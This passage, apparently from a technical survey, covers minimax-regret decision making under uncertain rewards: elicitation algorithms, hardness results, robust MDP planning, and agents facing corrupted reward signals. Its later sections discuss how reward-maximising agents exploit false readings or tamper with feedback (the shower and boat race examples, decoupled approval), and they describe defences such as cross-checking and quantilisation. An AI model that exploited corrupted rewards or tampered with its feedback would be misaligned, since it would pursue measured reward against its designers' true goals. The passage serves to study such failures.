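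With a = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. This is large for a rule that someone writes by hand but small for a dataset.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is prohibitive. In their example, a coding agent manages the software of an energy grid, and an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. They estimate that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to list millions or billions of them in case the first ones turn out to be unattainable. But the expression in brackets measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. That is about 30 bits if one outcome in a billion is safe. Unless safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, the total can be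 prohibitive only if p is very small.

The assumption of independent rewards matters most here. Two records that differ in a single log entry are each very hard to produce exactly, which makes p tiny, but their rewards would normally be almost the same. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent between cells. p is then the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could remain just as small, but they show this only for deterministic environments in which all the outcomes in a cell are equally attainable. If the agent could almost always reach a single cell, such as "the grid runs as it did before", 1/p would be close to 1 and the theorem would require only a few bits. In the example with 1,001 places, the ten bits that identify the hall are enough for a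 value of 0.8.

An objective with very little information can still be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from a uniform lottery over the best uninformed policies and chooses a new lottery by maximising

λ × (expected score on the objective) − (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting lottery).

A larger λ means stronger optimisation. For any positive number of bits, however small, there are provably an objective and a λ with which the agent does better than any uninformed policy, provided the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. This is because a small λ shifts probability slightly towards policies with high scores, which raises the true value if scores and true values are positively correlated across the starting lottery. However, a designer who doesn't know the true reward function has no direct way to tell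 when λ has become too large.

### When a small prediction error hides a large regret

In practice, designers often fit a reward function to data and measure how well it predicts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, connect prediction error to regret for agents that make a single choice in each context. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the predicted rewards, after subtracting the average error in each context. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward has an expected regret of at most

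2 × √(C − 1) × ε.

The coverage coefficient C measures how rare the relevant actions are in the data. With one context and two actions, C is one divided by the rarer action's share of the data. If half the data come from each room, C is 2 and the bound is 2ε. If only 1 per cent of the data come from room B, C is 100 and the bound is about 20ε.

This factor is large because a small average error can still cause high regret. Suppose room A is worth 0.5 and room B is worth 0, and the fitted reward function is correct for A but predicts 0.6 for B. If B makes up 1 per cent of the data, the root-mean-square error is only 0.06, but the agent still enters B, the worst room, and has a proportional regret of 1.

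Le Cam's method shows how much of this danger is unavoidable. In the earlier opposed pair, A is worth 0.5 for certain and B is worth either 0 or 1. Each record in the data has a 0.01 probability of coming from B, in which case it reveals B's reward. The data differ between the two possibilities only if B appears at least once, so with n records the total variation distance between the two data distributions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the worst-case proportional regret is at least ½ × 0.99ⁿ. This bound is about 0.18 for 100 records and 0.003 for 500. An agent can achieve it by tossing a coin to choose between A and B whenever B is missing from the data. An agent that relies on a fixed guess about B has twice the worst-case regret.

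Even with good coverage, a learner may fit the wrong feature of the rewards. Suppose the true rewards are 11 in room A and 10 in room B, and the learner must choose between two models, one that predicts (1, 0) and one that predicts (9, 10). The second is much closer to the observed rewards but ranks B above A, so a learner that fits individual rewards will choose it and enter B. If the learner instead fits the difference between the rooms, it will choose the first model, which predicts that difference exactly, and enter A.

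Lee and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the true reward is the sum of a function the learner could represent and an arbitrary term that depends only on the context. This term can't affect which action is best, but it can lead a learner that fits individual rewards to choose a worse one. In a case they construct, such a learner has positive regret with high probability, even with data from many contexts. In the same case, the probability that a learner fitting differences in reward between actions has any regret falls exponentially with the number of contexts.

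Fitting differences can do worse than fitting individual rewards because it discards information about the level of rewards. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, fitting individual rewards led to lower regret when the context added nothing to the reward and the data rarely included both a good and a bad action for the same context. They also tested both methods on choosing among responses from a language model, using three existing reward models to supply the true scores. With 512 scored responses per prompt, fitting differences reduced regret by 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 per cent under the three models.

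## How is a minimax-regret policy computed when the reward is partly known?

A designer usually knows something about the reward function, but not everything. The owner of the two rooms may have said that room A is worth at least 0.6, or that it is worth more than room B. Both statements are linear inequalities in the rewards, and Regan and Boutilier collect them in a system Cr ≤ c with one row per inequality. If the inequalities bound every reward, the reward set R is a polytope, like the achievable set D. For two rooms with rewards between 0 and 1, R is a square, and each new statement can remove part of it.

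With R in this form, finding the minimax regret becomes a minimisation problem:

minimise δ

subject to r·g − r·d ≤ δ for every g in D and every r in R.

The unknowns are the number δ and the agent's visit distribution d, which must satisfy the flow equations given earlier. (Regan and Boutilier's version of those equations has a misprint on the matrix's diagonal, which Oh and Kim print correctly.) Every constraint is linear in δ and d, but there are infinitely many constraints, so this is not an ordinary linear program. Most of the constraints are redundant, because for fixed policies the left-hand side is linear in r and is therefore largest at a corner of R, and at each corner only the best competitor g matters. But R can have far too many corners to list. If it consists of separate upper and lower bounds on 50 rewards, it has 2⁵⁰ corners, which is more than 10¹⁵.

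### Why the problem does not split into stages

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP by working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. This also works for Wald's criterion, which maximises the worst-case value, when each reward has its own bounds. In the worst case, every reward then equals its lower bound, whatever the agent does.

Regret has no such fixed worst case. A high reward in room B raises the regret of an agent that spends less time there than its competitor and lowers it for one that spends more. Regan and Boutilier warn that solving the problem stage by stage would give the adversary too much power, because it could choose new rewards at each stage. In the hall, it could see the result of the coin toss and then make the chosen door the wrong one, so randomising would gain the agent nothing. No single reward function makes both doors wrong, so the computation has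 to make the adversary commit to one reward function for the agent's whole life.

### Adding constraints as they are needed

Regan and Boutilier's algorithm starts with few constraints and adds others only when the current policy violates them. This is a form of Benders' decomposition, a standard technique for large optimisation problems. The master problem finds the best policy against the reward functions and competitors collected so far. The subproblem takes that policy and finds the reward function in R, with its optimal policy, that causes the largest regret. If this regret exceeds the master problem's δ, the algorithm adds the corresponding constraint and solves the master problem again. If the two values are equal, the policy satisfies every constraint in the full program and is minimax-optimal.

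The two-room example under total uncertainty takes three rounds to solve. To keep the numbers simple, let γ approach 1, which makes the fair coin's worst-case regret 0.5 instead of 0.45. Let p be the probability of entering room A. The master problem starts with only the constraint δ ≥ 0, so any policy solves it, and we can start with "always A" (p = 1).

| Round | Constraints in the master problem | Policy | δ | Worst reward function | Its regret |
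|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ ≥ 0 | Always A | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | add p ≤ δ | Always B | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | add 1 − p ≤ δ | Fair coin | 0.5 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 |

After the first round, the master problem contains only the reward function that punishes room A, so its solution is a policy that always chooses room B. The policy divides its choice between the two rooms only once both reward functions are in the list. In the third round, the subproblem yields no regret above 0.5, so the algorithm stops after using two of the square's four corners.

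In every round, δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret and the subproblem's answer is an upper bound, so a designer can stop early and know the largest possible error. On 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between the bounds shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

### Finding the worst reward function

The master problem is about as easy as solving an ordinary MDP. Almost all the computing time goes into the subproblem, which optimizes over r and g together. Its objective is nonlinear because it contains r·g, the product of two unknowns.

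One could alternate between finding the best competing policy g for a fixed reward function r and finding the worst r for that g. Each step is a linear program, but the process can stop before reaching the maximum regret. Suppose the agent enters room A with probability 0.3 and room B otherwise. If r starts at (0, 1), which rewards only room B, the best g always enters room B, and the worst r for that g is again (0, 1). The process stops at a regret of 0.3, although the maximum is 0.7, under (1, 0).

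Regan and Boutilier avoid the product by describing the competitor through its values. Let V(s) be the best discounted total obtainable from state s under r, and let Q(s, a) be the total from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Their program is, in the scale used here,

maximise (1 − γ) × Σ Pr(start in s) × V(s) − r·d

subject to Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(t | s, a) × V(t)

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)

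V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M × (1 − I(s, a)),

with r in R. The variable I(s, a) is 1 for the action that the competitor takes in s and 0 for the others. The last constraint is necessary because the objective pushes V upwards and the one before it sets only a lower limit. For the chosen action the two constraints together force V(s) to equal Q(s, a). For the other actions, the large constant M makes the upper limit harmless. The policy d is fixed here, so everything is linear, but the program now has a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. Programs of this kind are called mixed-integer programs. In the tests, the time for the exact computation grew faster than linearly with the number of states, which made it practical only for small MDPs.

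Allowing I(s, a) to take fractional values turns the subproblem into a linear program. Its V is no longer accurate, but the reward function it finds still lies in R, and solving the MDP for that reward function gives a regret the policy could actually have. Over 100 random MDPs per size, the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent. The linear program may miss the worst reward function, so the reported regret can be too low but never too high. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore needs to solve the exact subproblem, at least for the final policy.

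### Where the difficulty comes from

According to Oh and Kim, Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy for an uncertain reward is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Finding the worst reward function must be the hard part, because a polynomial-time method for it would let the ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for convex problems, solve the whole program in polynomial time. The search is hard because a few inequalities can describe a polytope with exponentially many corners. If R is instead a list of m reward functions, the problem is no longer hard. The designer solves m ordinary MDPs to find the best value under each reward function, then solves a single linear program with one regret constraint per reward function.

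Xu and Mannor's result concerns absolute regret over a general reward polytope, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that linear programming can minimise proportional regret under total uncertainty.

### What one question is worth

If the owner can answer questions, the designer doesn't need to settle for the first minimax-regret policy. Regan and Boutilier study bound queries, which ask whether the reward for one action in one state is at least some number. In the hall, each answer changes the largest amount by which either room could be better than the other. Let u be the largest possible lead of room A over room B, and v the largest possible lead of B over A. An agent that enters A with probability p risks u × (1 − p) if A is better and v × p if B is better. The larger of the two is smallest when

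p = u/(u + v), with a regret of uv/(u + v).

| What the agent knows | u | v | Probability of entering A | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards lie between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A is worth at least 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| A is worth at most 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| A is worth at least 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| A is worth at least 0.5, B at most 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

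Asking whether A is worth at least 0.6 therefore limits regret to 0.375, whatever the answer. Asking about 0.5 instead limits it to 0.333, the lowest limit that a single question about A can guarantee. Regan and Boutilier always ask about the midpoint of the current interval.

A second question, about room B, may settle the choice of policy. If the owner says that A's reward is in the upper half of its interval and B's is in the lower half, "always A" has no regret, even though each reward is still known only to within half its interval. If both rewards fall in the same half, the problem is the original at half the scale, with a minimax regret of 0.25. If the two rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, each pair of questions settles the choice with probability one half, so settling it takes four questions on average.

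Learning that A is worth at least 0.6 lowers ordinary minimax regret from 0.5 to 0.286 but leaves minimax proportional regret at 0.5, because the rewards (1, 0) and (0.6, 1) are both still possible and rank the rooms in opposite orders. Only an answer that rules out one of those orders lowers proportional regret. The fall in ordinary regret is a real gain only if the owner and the designer agree on what the reward scale means.

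Bound queries can supply such a scale. Regan and Boutilier note that a designer can turn each one into a standard gamble, a device from decision analysis in which the owner compares two prospects without putting a number on either. For example, the designer offers her a choice between a step in room A and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the best possible step and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. If she prefers the step in room A, its reward is at least 0.6 on a scale where the worst step is 0 and the best is 1.

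### Which question to ask

Regan and Boutilier compare two simple rules for choosing the state and action to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the state and action whose reward has the widest interval. "Current solution" multiplies the width of each interval by the time that either the minimax-regret policy or the adversary's competing policy spends in that state taking that action, and picks the largest result. A reward that neither policy collects can't affect the current regret, so the second rule doesn't select it.

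The hall's reward may be as uncertain as those of the rooms, but learning it is useless because every policy spends the same time there. "Halve largest gap" may still select the hall for a query. With γ = 0.9, "current solution" gives the hall a weight of only 0.1, against 0.9 for the room that the competitor enters, but it too will lead to a query about the hall once the intervals for the rooms are narrow enough. Weighting by the *difference* between the two policies' visits would rule the hall out, because regret is r·(g − d) and the two visit shares, g and d, are equal there.

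To test the rules, Regan and Boutilier generated 20 random MDPs with ten states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action could lead to only a few states. They drew the true rewards from a fixed interval, placed random bounds around each of the 50 state-action rewards, and used the true rewards to answer the queries. They tried each of the two query rules with both minimax-regret policies and policies computed by Wald's maximin criterion.

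Minimax regret with the "current solution" rule did best. On average, it reached a worst-case regret of zero, which proves the policy optimal, after fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per unknown reward. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions but needed the rest to prove that the policy was good. It asked no questions about most rewards and as many as eight about a few. By the end, the combined length of the intervals was still 67.8 per cent of the original. The "halve largest gap" rule reduced it to 15.6 per cent but lowered regret more slowly, because much of the information it gathered did not affect the choice of policy.

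The combination also achieved better worst-case value than the maximin methods, which optimize that criterion, except at the very start. The two-room example suggests one reason. Once the agent knows that A is worth at least 0.5, the maximin policy always enters A, since B might be worth nothing. The "current solution" rule then gives B no weight, so the agent keeps asking about A and never discovers that B is worth 1. The minimax-regret policy still enters B a third of the time, so B remains a candidate for the next question.

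The second test used the server problem described at the start, with two servers, three levels of demand and three units of resource. This gives 90 states, ten actions and 900 unknown rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned 106.5 distinct rewards on average, about 12 per cent of the total. With the corresponding maximin method, the questions concerned 68 per cent of the rewards. Each policy took less than three seconds to compute with the fractional shortcut. That shortcut can understate worst-case regret, so the loss under the true reward function is better evidence here, and it also fell almost to zero.

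These results assume that the owner's answers are correct. If the owner wrongly says that A is worth at least 0.5 and correctly says that B is worth at most 0.5, the algorithm computes a regret of zero. But the true rewards might be 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and the agent would then lose 0.5. A false answer can remove the true reward function from R, and the guarantee covers only the reward functions that remain in R. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to later work. They also acknowledge that people may confuse the reward of a state with its value. An owner who likes the hall because it leads to a good room may overstate the reward for a step in the hall itself.

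### Using policies that are optimal for some candidate

The subproblem is hard because it searches over reward functions and competitors at once. If the designer already has a list of possible competitors, one linear program per competitor finds the reward function under which that competitor most outperforms the agent. The list needs to include only the policies that are optimal for some reward function in R, which are called nondominated. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) gives an algorithm that builds the list by repeatedly looking for a reward function under which some new policy beats every policy found so far. The paper reports that a small part of the list can give a very close approximation to minimax regret.

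The full list may be very long, since an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, and many of them can be nondominated. For the ten switches with additive worths, all 1,024 configurations are on the list, even though the minimax-regret policy is to toss a coin for each switch.

Oh and Kim speed up the search by using the geometry of the reward set. Each nondominated policy is optimal throughout a convex region of R, and together these regions fill R. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary reward function, solves the MDP and finds the flat faces that bound the region containing that function. It then steps across each face, solves the MDP on the other side, and repeats this until it finds no new policy. In the two-room hall, the diagonal of the square separates the region where A is best from the region where B is best, so the algorithm finds both policies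 after one crossing. For the switches, crossing a face reverses the sign of one switch's worth.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, whereas the linear programs in the 2010 algorithm become larger as the list grows. Oh and Kim also tested an approximate version that follows random straight lines through R. Problems with 64 states, five actions and four unknown reward parameters had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average. The approximate version came within 5 per cent of the minimax regret in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for the 2010 algorithm stopped early. It needed about 730 policies, ten times as many as the 2010 algorithm, because it has no rule for finding the important ones first.

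These tests had only two to four unknown reward parameters, fewer than the 50 and 900 in the elicitation experiments. With 64 states, going from three parameters to four increased the number of nondominated policies more than eightfold. A designer who asks questions can avoid building the whole list, since each answer removes part of R. Regan and Boutilier therefore add and discard policies as the answers arrive, with a provable bound on the error whenever the computation stops (*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, 2011).

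### Sampling when the transitions are uncertain too

The methods so far assume that the transition probabilities are known. If these are also uncertain, a policy no longer has a single visit distribution, and the linear program no longer applies. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013) used sampling to extend minimax regret to this case. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, develop the approach for problems with a fixed number of steps. They sample a finite set of MDPs and minimise the largest regret over that set. Each sample specifies all the transitions and rewards together, so it preserves any dependence between them.

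A sample of reward functions can miss the worst case. Suppose the transitions in the hall are known and, in the samples, room A is better by at most 0.8 and room B by at most 0.6. By the formula above, the policy chooses room A with probability 0.571 and has a worst-case regret of 0.343 over the samples. But if the rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the policy's worst-case regret is 0.571.

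Even for a finite sample, Ahmed and colleagues need a mixed-integer program, which they can solve only approximately for randomised policies. They therefore try two substitutes for regret. One adds up, along the agent's path, the difference between the best immediate reward in each state and the immediate reward of the action taken. The other leads to an algorithm that changes the policy for one time step at a time, looking for a policy that no single-step change can improve.

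In tests on inventory control and disaster rescue, the one-step-at-a-time algorithm consistently produced lower worst-case regret than the direct approximation. The direct method was itself inexact, so this doesn't make the substitutes better objectives. The measure based on immediate rewards can also be badly misleading. In the hall, both doors give the same immediate reward and no choices remain afterwards, so every policy scores zero.

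### A stage-by-stage equation for regret

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* returns to dynamic programming with a measure that does look ahead. For one known MDP, define the gap of an action as the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally from then on. The regret of a policy π from state s then satisfies

regret(s) = Σ π(a | s) × [gap(s, a) + Σ P(t | s, a) × regret(t)],

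where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Regret is thus the expected total of the gaps along the agent's path. If a policy always makes one mistake that costs 2, and half the time makes another that costs 3, its regret is 3.5.

The paper applies this equation to a set of possible MDPs by letting an adversary choose the worst one at each step. It claims the result is exact when the uncertainties are independent, meaning that the parameters for one state and action don't restrict the parameters for any other. It argues that an adversary who can combine parameters freely gains nothing from choosing them one step at a time.

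The two rooms are a counterexample. Let each room independently be worth 0 or 1. The gap for entering A depends on the rewards in both rooms. The adversary picks (0, 1) for the action "enter A" and (1, 0) for "enter B", so both gaps are 1 and every policy appears to have a regret of 1. Choosing a room by a fair coin has a true worst-case regret of 0.5. Independence lets the adversary combine parameters from different MDPs, but a single MDP has only one optimal value, and each gap is measured against the optimal value of a different MDP. A February 2023 version of *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* includes a corrigendum that acknowledges an error in the original.

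The stage-by-stage figure is still a valid upper bound, since the adversary may choose the same MDP at every step. For dependent uncertainties, the paper tightens this bound by letting the adversary change the MDP only once every n steps. A larger n brings the problem closer to true minimax regret, but each step requires much more computation. The experimental results don't depend on the exactness claim, because the policies were evaluated directly on the sampled MDPs. In a disaster-rescue problem with uncertain obstacles and swamps, the average worst-case regret fell from 0.58 for n = 1 to 0.34 for n = 2 and 0.30 for n = 3, where 1 is the regret of the worst method tested on each instance. The substitute based on immediate rewards scored 0.84 with n = 1.

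### Deterministic policies and small sets of policies

Some designers can't use a randomised policy, perhaps because a regulator or a human team must approve a fixed rule for each situation. Forbidding randomisation makes the computation harder, even with only two candidate reward functions. Suppose the agent passes through three states in turn and chooses between two actions in each. The states have stakes of 3, 5 and 7, adjusted for discounting. Under one reward function, the first action earns the stake and the second earns nothing. The other reward function reverses this. Tossing a fair coin in each state gives an expected regret of 7.5 under both. A deterministic policy must divide the stakes into two groups as evenly as possible, and the most even split is 7 against 8, which gives a worst-case regret of 8. With many states, finding the most even split is the partition problem, which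 is NP-hard, whereas a randomised agent can still toss a fair coin in each state.

In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for deterministic, memoryless policies when both transitions and rewards may vary. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition can be satisfied in up to three ways. Each condition becomes an MDP, and each variable becomes a state in which the agent's action sets the variable to true or false. The agent earns the reward in an MDP if one of its choices satisfies that condition. If the rewards offset any discounting, a policy with zero regret exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every condition.

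The exact algorithm KAPS searches through restrictions on the agent's actions. For each restriction, it solves every candidate MDP separately and takes the largest loss relative to the unrestricted optimum. This loss is a lower bound on the worst-case regret of any policy that obeys the restriction, so KAPS discards the restriction if it has already found a policy with lower worst-case regret. In the hall example, forbidding room A reduces the optimal value by 1 under (1, 0), and forbidding room B reduces it by 1 under (0, 1), so no deterministic policy has a worst-case regret below 1.

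On 13 test problems with 5 to 20 candidate MDPs and a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its policy optimal nine times, while an existing exact method, a mixed-integer program, did so three times. KAPS also found the lowest regret on 11 of the problems and was within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. In one disaster-rescue problem, its regret was 0.34, against 0.57 for the three-step version of the regret equation and 0.56 for the mixed-integer program.

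KAPS can also prepare several policies when the designer will learn the true MDP shortly before the agent acts. For example, a rescue team might rehearse a few plans and choose between them after inspecting the site. KAPS divides the candidate MDPs into k groups and finds a policy for each. On all the benchmarks, the largest fall in regret came from preparing a second policy, which removed the regret completely on two of them.

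That pattern depends on the candidates being few or similar. With ten locked rooms under total uncertainty, nine deterministic policies still leave one room uncovered. All the reward could be in that room, so the worst-case regret remains 1 until the designer prepares a tenth policy. Randomised policies reduce regret more steadily. Two policies that each choose evenly among five rooms reduce it from 0.9 to 0.8, and five policies that each cover two rooms reduce it to 0.5.

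## What can be guaranteed when only part of the reward signal is wrong?

The elicitation methods in the previous section lose their guarantees if even one of the owner's answers is false. An agent can still have a guarantee if it knows how many of its reward readings may be false, even if it doesn't know which ones. Everitt and colleagues study this case after proving that an agent whose readings may all be wrong cannot guarantee that it will lose less than half of the worst possible loss. In their model, every state has a true reward and a reading, and a state is corrupt if the two differ. A limit on the number of corrupt states protects agents that can cross-check their readings and, to some extent, agents that choose partly at random, but not agents that simply maximise expected reward.

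### Two assumptions that make the problem easier

The first assumption, limited corruption, is that the reading is always correct in some states, called safe, and that at most q of the other states, called risky, are corrupt. For a robot, the safe states might be those in the laboratory where its designers have checked the sensors.

Under this assumption, the proof of the impossibility theorem fails, because the proof reverses every true reward while keeping the readings the same. If the original readings are all accurate, the reversed version needs a false reading in every state whose reward isn't exactly one half. With 100 such states and q = 1, the agent can rule out the reversed version. The assumption doesn't limit the size of an error. Everitt and colleagues considered requiring every reading to be close to the truth, but the shower and boat race examples violate that requirement.

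The second assumption is that the environment is easy, which has three parts:

- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. This excludes traps such as the locked rooms.
- The agent can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them are therefore worth 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more.

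The third part excludes environments where a single state has all the reward and a false reading of 0 hides it. Everitt and colleagues admit that the second part rarely holds outside toy problems. They include it partly because it strengthens their next result, in which agents fail even though the environment is easy.

### Why maximising expected reward still fails

Everitt and colleagues compare two agents. One maximises the expected total of its readings. The other treats the readings only as evidence, and uses a prior over the possible MDPs to maximise expected *true* reward. The second agent would stay away from the shower if it concluded that the reading there was probably false.

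Both agents can still fail almost completely. For any number n of risky states and any q from 2 to n, there is a class of problems that satisfies both assumptions but where each agent's worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n. This is the largest possible regret per step, because rewards in this class lie between 1/n and 1.

Suppose there are ten rooms and the agent can walk from any room to any other in one step. The reward reading is 0.1 in room 1, 0.2 in room 2, and so on up to 1 in room 10. After exploring, the first agent settles in room 10. But the same readings could also come from an MDP in which the true reward is 0.1 in room 10 and 1 in room 1. Only those two readings are then false, and the true rewards are the same ten numbers in a different order, so both assumptions hold. The agent sees the same readings in both MDPs, so it settles in room 10 in the second one too. There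 it gets 0.1 per step when it could have had 1, a regret of 0.9.

The second agent might distrust the reading of 1 and prefer the room that reads 0.9. The class then contains another MDP in which the room that reads 0.9 is worth 0.1 and room 1 is worth 1, so the agent again loses 0.9. A different prior only changes which room has to be corrupt. The proof assumes that the prior makes one room strictly the best once the agent has seen all the readings, which is true of almost every prior.

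The theorem concerns the worst case, which the second agent does not optimize for. Its *expected* regret may be tiny if its prior makes this combination of two faults very unlikely. It fails here because it always prefers one particular room, and the adversary can choose faults that exploit that preference.

### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent sees the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If that reading is too high, no other reading contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s receives a reading for some randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. Some states may not be observable from others. In this setting, a corrupt state is one that gives false readings, whichever state they describe.

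Suppose there are two rooms with an open door between them, and at most one is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the agent observes a reward of 0.5 in room A and 1 in room B. The true rewards may be (0.5, 1), or (0.5, 0) if room B is corrupt. These two possibilities are an opposed pair, so the bound of one half applies. With decoupled feedback, the agent gets readings for both rooms from each room. If it gets 0.5 for A and 1 for B in both places, those must be the true rewards, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt.

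Two viewpoints are enough here only because they agree. If they disagreed, the agent couldn't tell which was corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can always learn the true reward function if, for every state s′, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state.
- It can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

In the first case, the agent can trust the reading from the safe state. In the second, at most q readings are false, so at least q + 1 are correct and a majority vote gives the right answer.

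The agent also has to collect the readings. In the proof it wanders at random until it has seen every observable pair of states, which takes an expected number of steps of at most

4 × D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D, the diameter, is the largest expected travel time between two states by the quickest route. With 25 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5, this is about 330 billion steps. The bound grows exponentially with the diameter because a random walk rarely finds the quickest route, so it says little about how long a more purposeful explorer would need.

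With such feedback, the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward no longer fails, and its average regret per step approaches zero. A policy that first learns the rewards as above and then runs a standard learning algorithm would bring its average regret to zero in every MDP in the class. The Bayesian agent's prior gives every MDP a positive probability, so if the agent kept losing a fixed amount per step in some MDP, its expected reward would eventually fall below that policy's. This can't happen, because the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward.

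### Which sources of evidence allow cross-checking

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to several proposals for teaching an agent its goal. Stories can describe almost any state, and an agent can hear them almost anywhere, so each state may have many viewpoints. A supervisor can evaluate situations while the agent is safely in the laboratory. The house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

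Watching a person act is less reliable, because her actions mostly give information about nearby states. In one example, an agent in room B always sees a person trying to stay there, although she leaves half the time. She may want to stay and often fail, or she may be trying to leave and succeeding half the time, while a fault in room B makes the agent misperceive her actions. Both explanations predict the same observations, and her actions in room A have no effect that could distinguish them. If the agent considers faults unlikely, it stays in room B, which has the maximum regret under the second explanation.

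Cross-checking works best against faults that depend on where the agent is. A supervisor who wrongly believes the shower is good for robots will give the same answer in the kitchen and in the laboratory, so a majority vote will confirm the mistake. Everitt and colleagues note that biased supervisors need different assumptions, and that the impossibility theorem applies again if every state may be corrupt in a consistent way.

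*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies decoupling to actions. The agent draws two actions independently, asks its supervisor about one and carries out the other. Because the draws are independent, the agent is no more likely to be tampering when it asks about a tampering action than when it asks about any other action, so the feedback doesn't reinforce tampering.

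An agent may also detect false readings without a second viewpoint if it knows something about how true rewards vary between states. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the true rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between them, and that corrupt readings break this rule more badly than any correct reading does. Their algorithm marks states as corrupt, starting with the one that breaks the rule most, until the remaining readings are all consistent. In one of their grids, the best corner is worth 10 and rewards fall gradually with distance from it, but two other corners worth 6 each read 11, which stands out next to readings of 6 and 7. An agent that trusted the readings earned an average true reward of 48. One that used the algorithm earned 64, as much as an agent that saw the true rewards,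 but needed about twice as many episodes to learn. The designer has to supply the measure of distance, and the algorithm would miss a fault that raised the readings smoothly over a whole region.

### Choosing at random among high readings

An agent with only ordinary feedback can still limit its loss by not trying to maximise the measured reward. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such method, called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent.

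In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent first visits every state. It then picks one at random from all those with a reading of at least δ, goes there and stays. Let c be the share of states that may be corrupt, and suppose that none are known to be safe. In an easy environment, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most c/(1 − δ). In the worst case a corrupt state is worth nothing, and every other state that qualifies is worth at least δ. The agent's average true reward per step is therefore at least

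δ × (1 − c/(1 − δ)).

(The easy-environment assumption limits true rewards, while the agent selects by readings, so a fault could hide a good state by giving it a low reading. But each hidden state uses up one of the q faults, and the bound still holds.)

A high threshold makes the correct readings more valuable but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. To find the best threshold, write x for 1 − δ. The guarantee is then

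(1 − x) × (1 − c/x) = 1 + c − (x + c/x),

and x + c/x is smallest when x = √c. The best threshold is therefore 1 − √c. The guaranteed reward is (1 − √c)², and since no policy can earn more than 1 per step,

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √c)².

If one room in 100 may be corrupt, √c is 0.1 and the best threshold is 0.9. The agent has at most one chance in ten of picking the corrupt room and otherwise earns at least 0.9, so its average is at least 0.81 and its regret at most 0.19. Other thresholds give weaker guarantees:

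| Threshold δ | Largest chance of a corrupt room | Bound on regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

If only one state in 1,000 may be corrupt, the bound falls to about 0.06. For the ten rooms with two false readings, the bound is 0.69, a much smaller improvement on the 0.9 that the maximising agents could lose.

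Other common ways of adding randomness don't give this protection. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with reward 0.9, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state whose observed reward is 1 and true reward is 0. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, and occasionally a random one, will nearly always be in the corrupt state, because even its random actions usually lead there. The quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it ends up in the uncorrupted one half the time.

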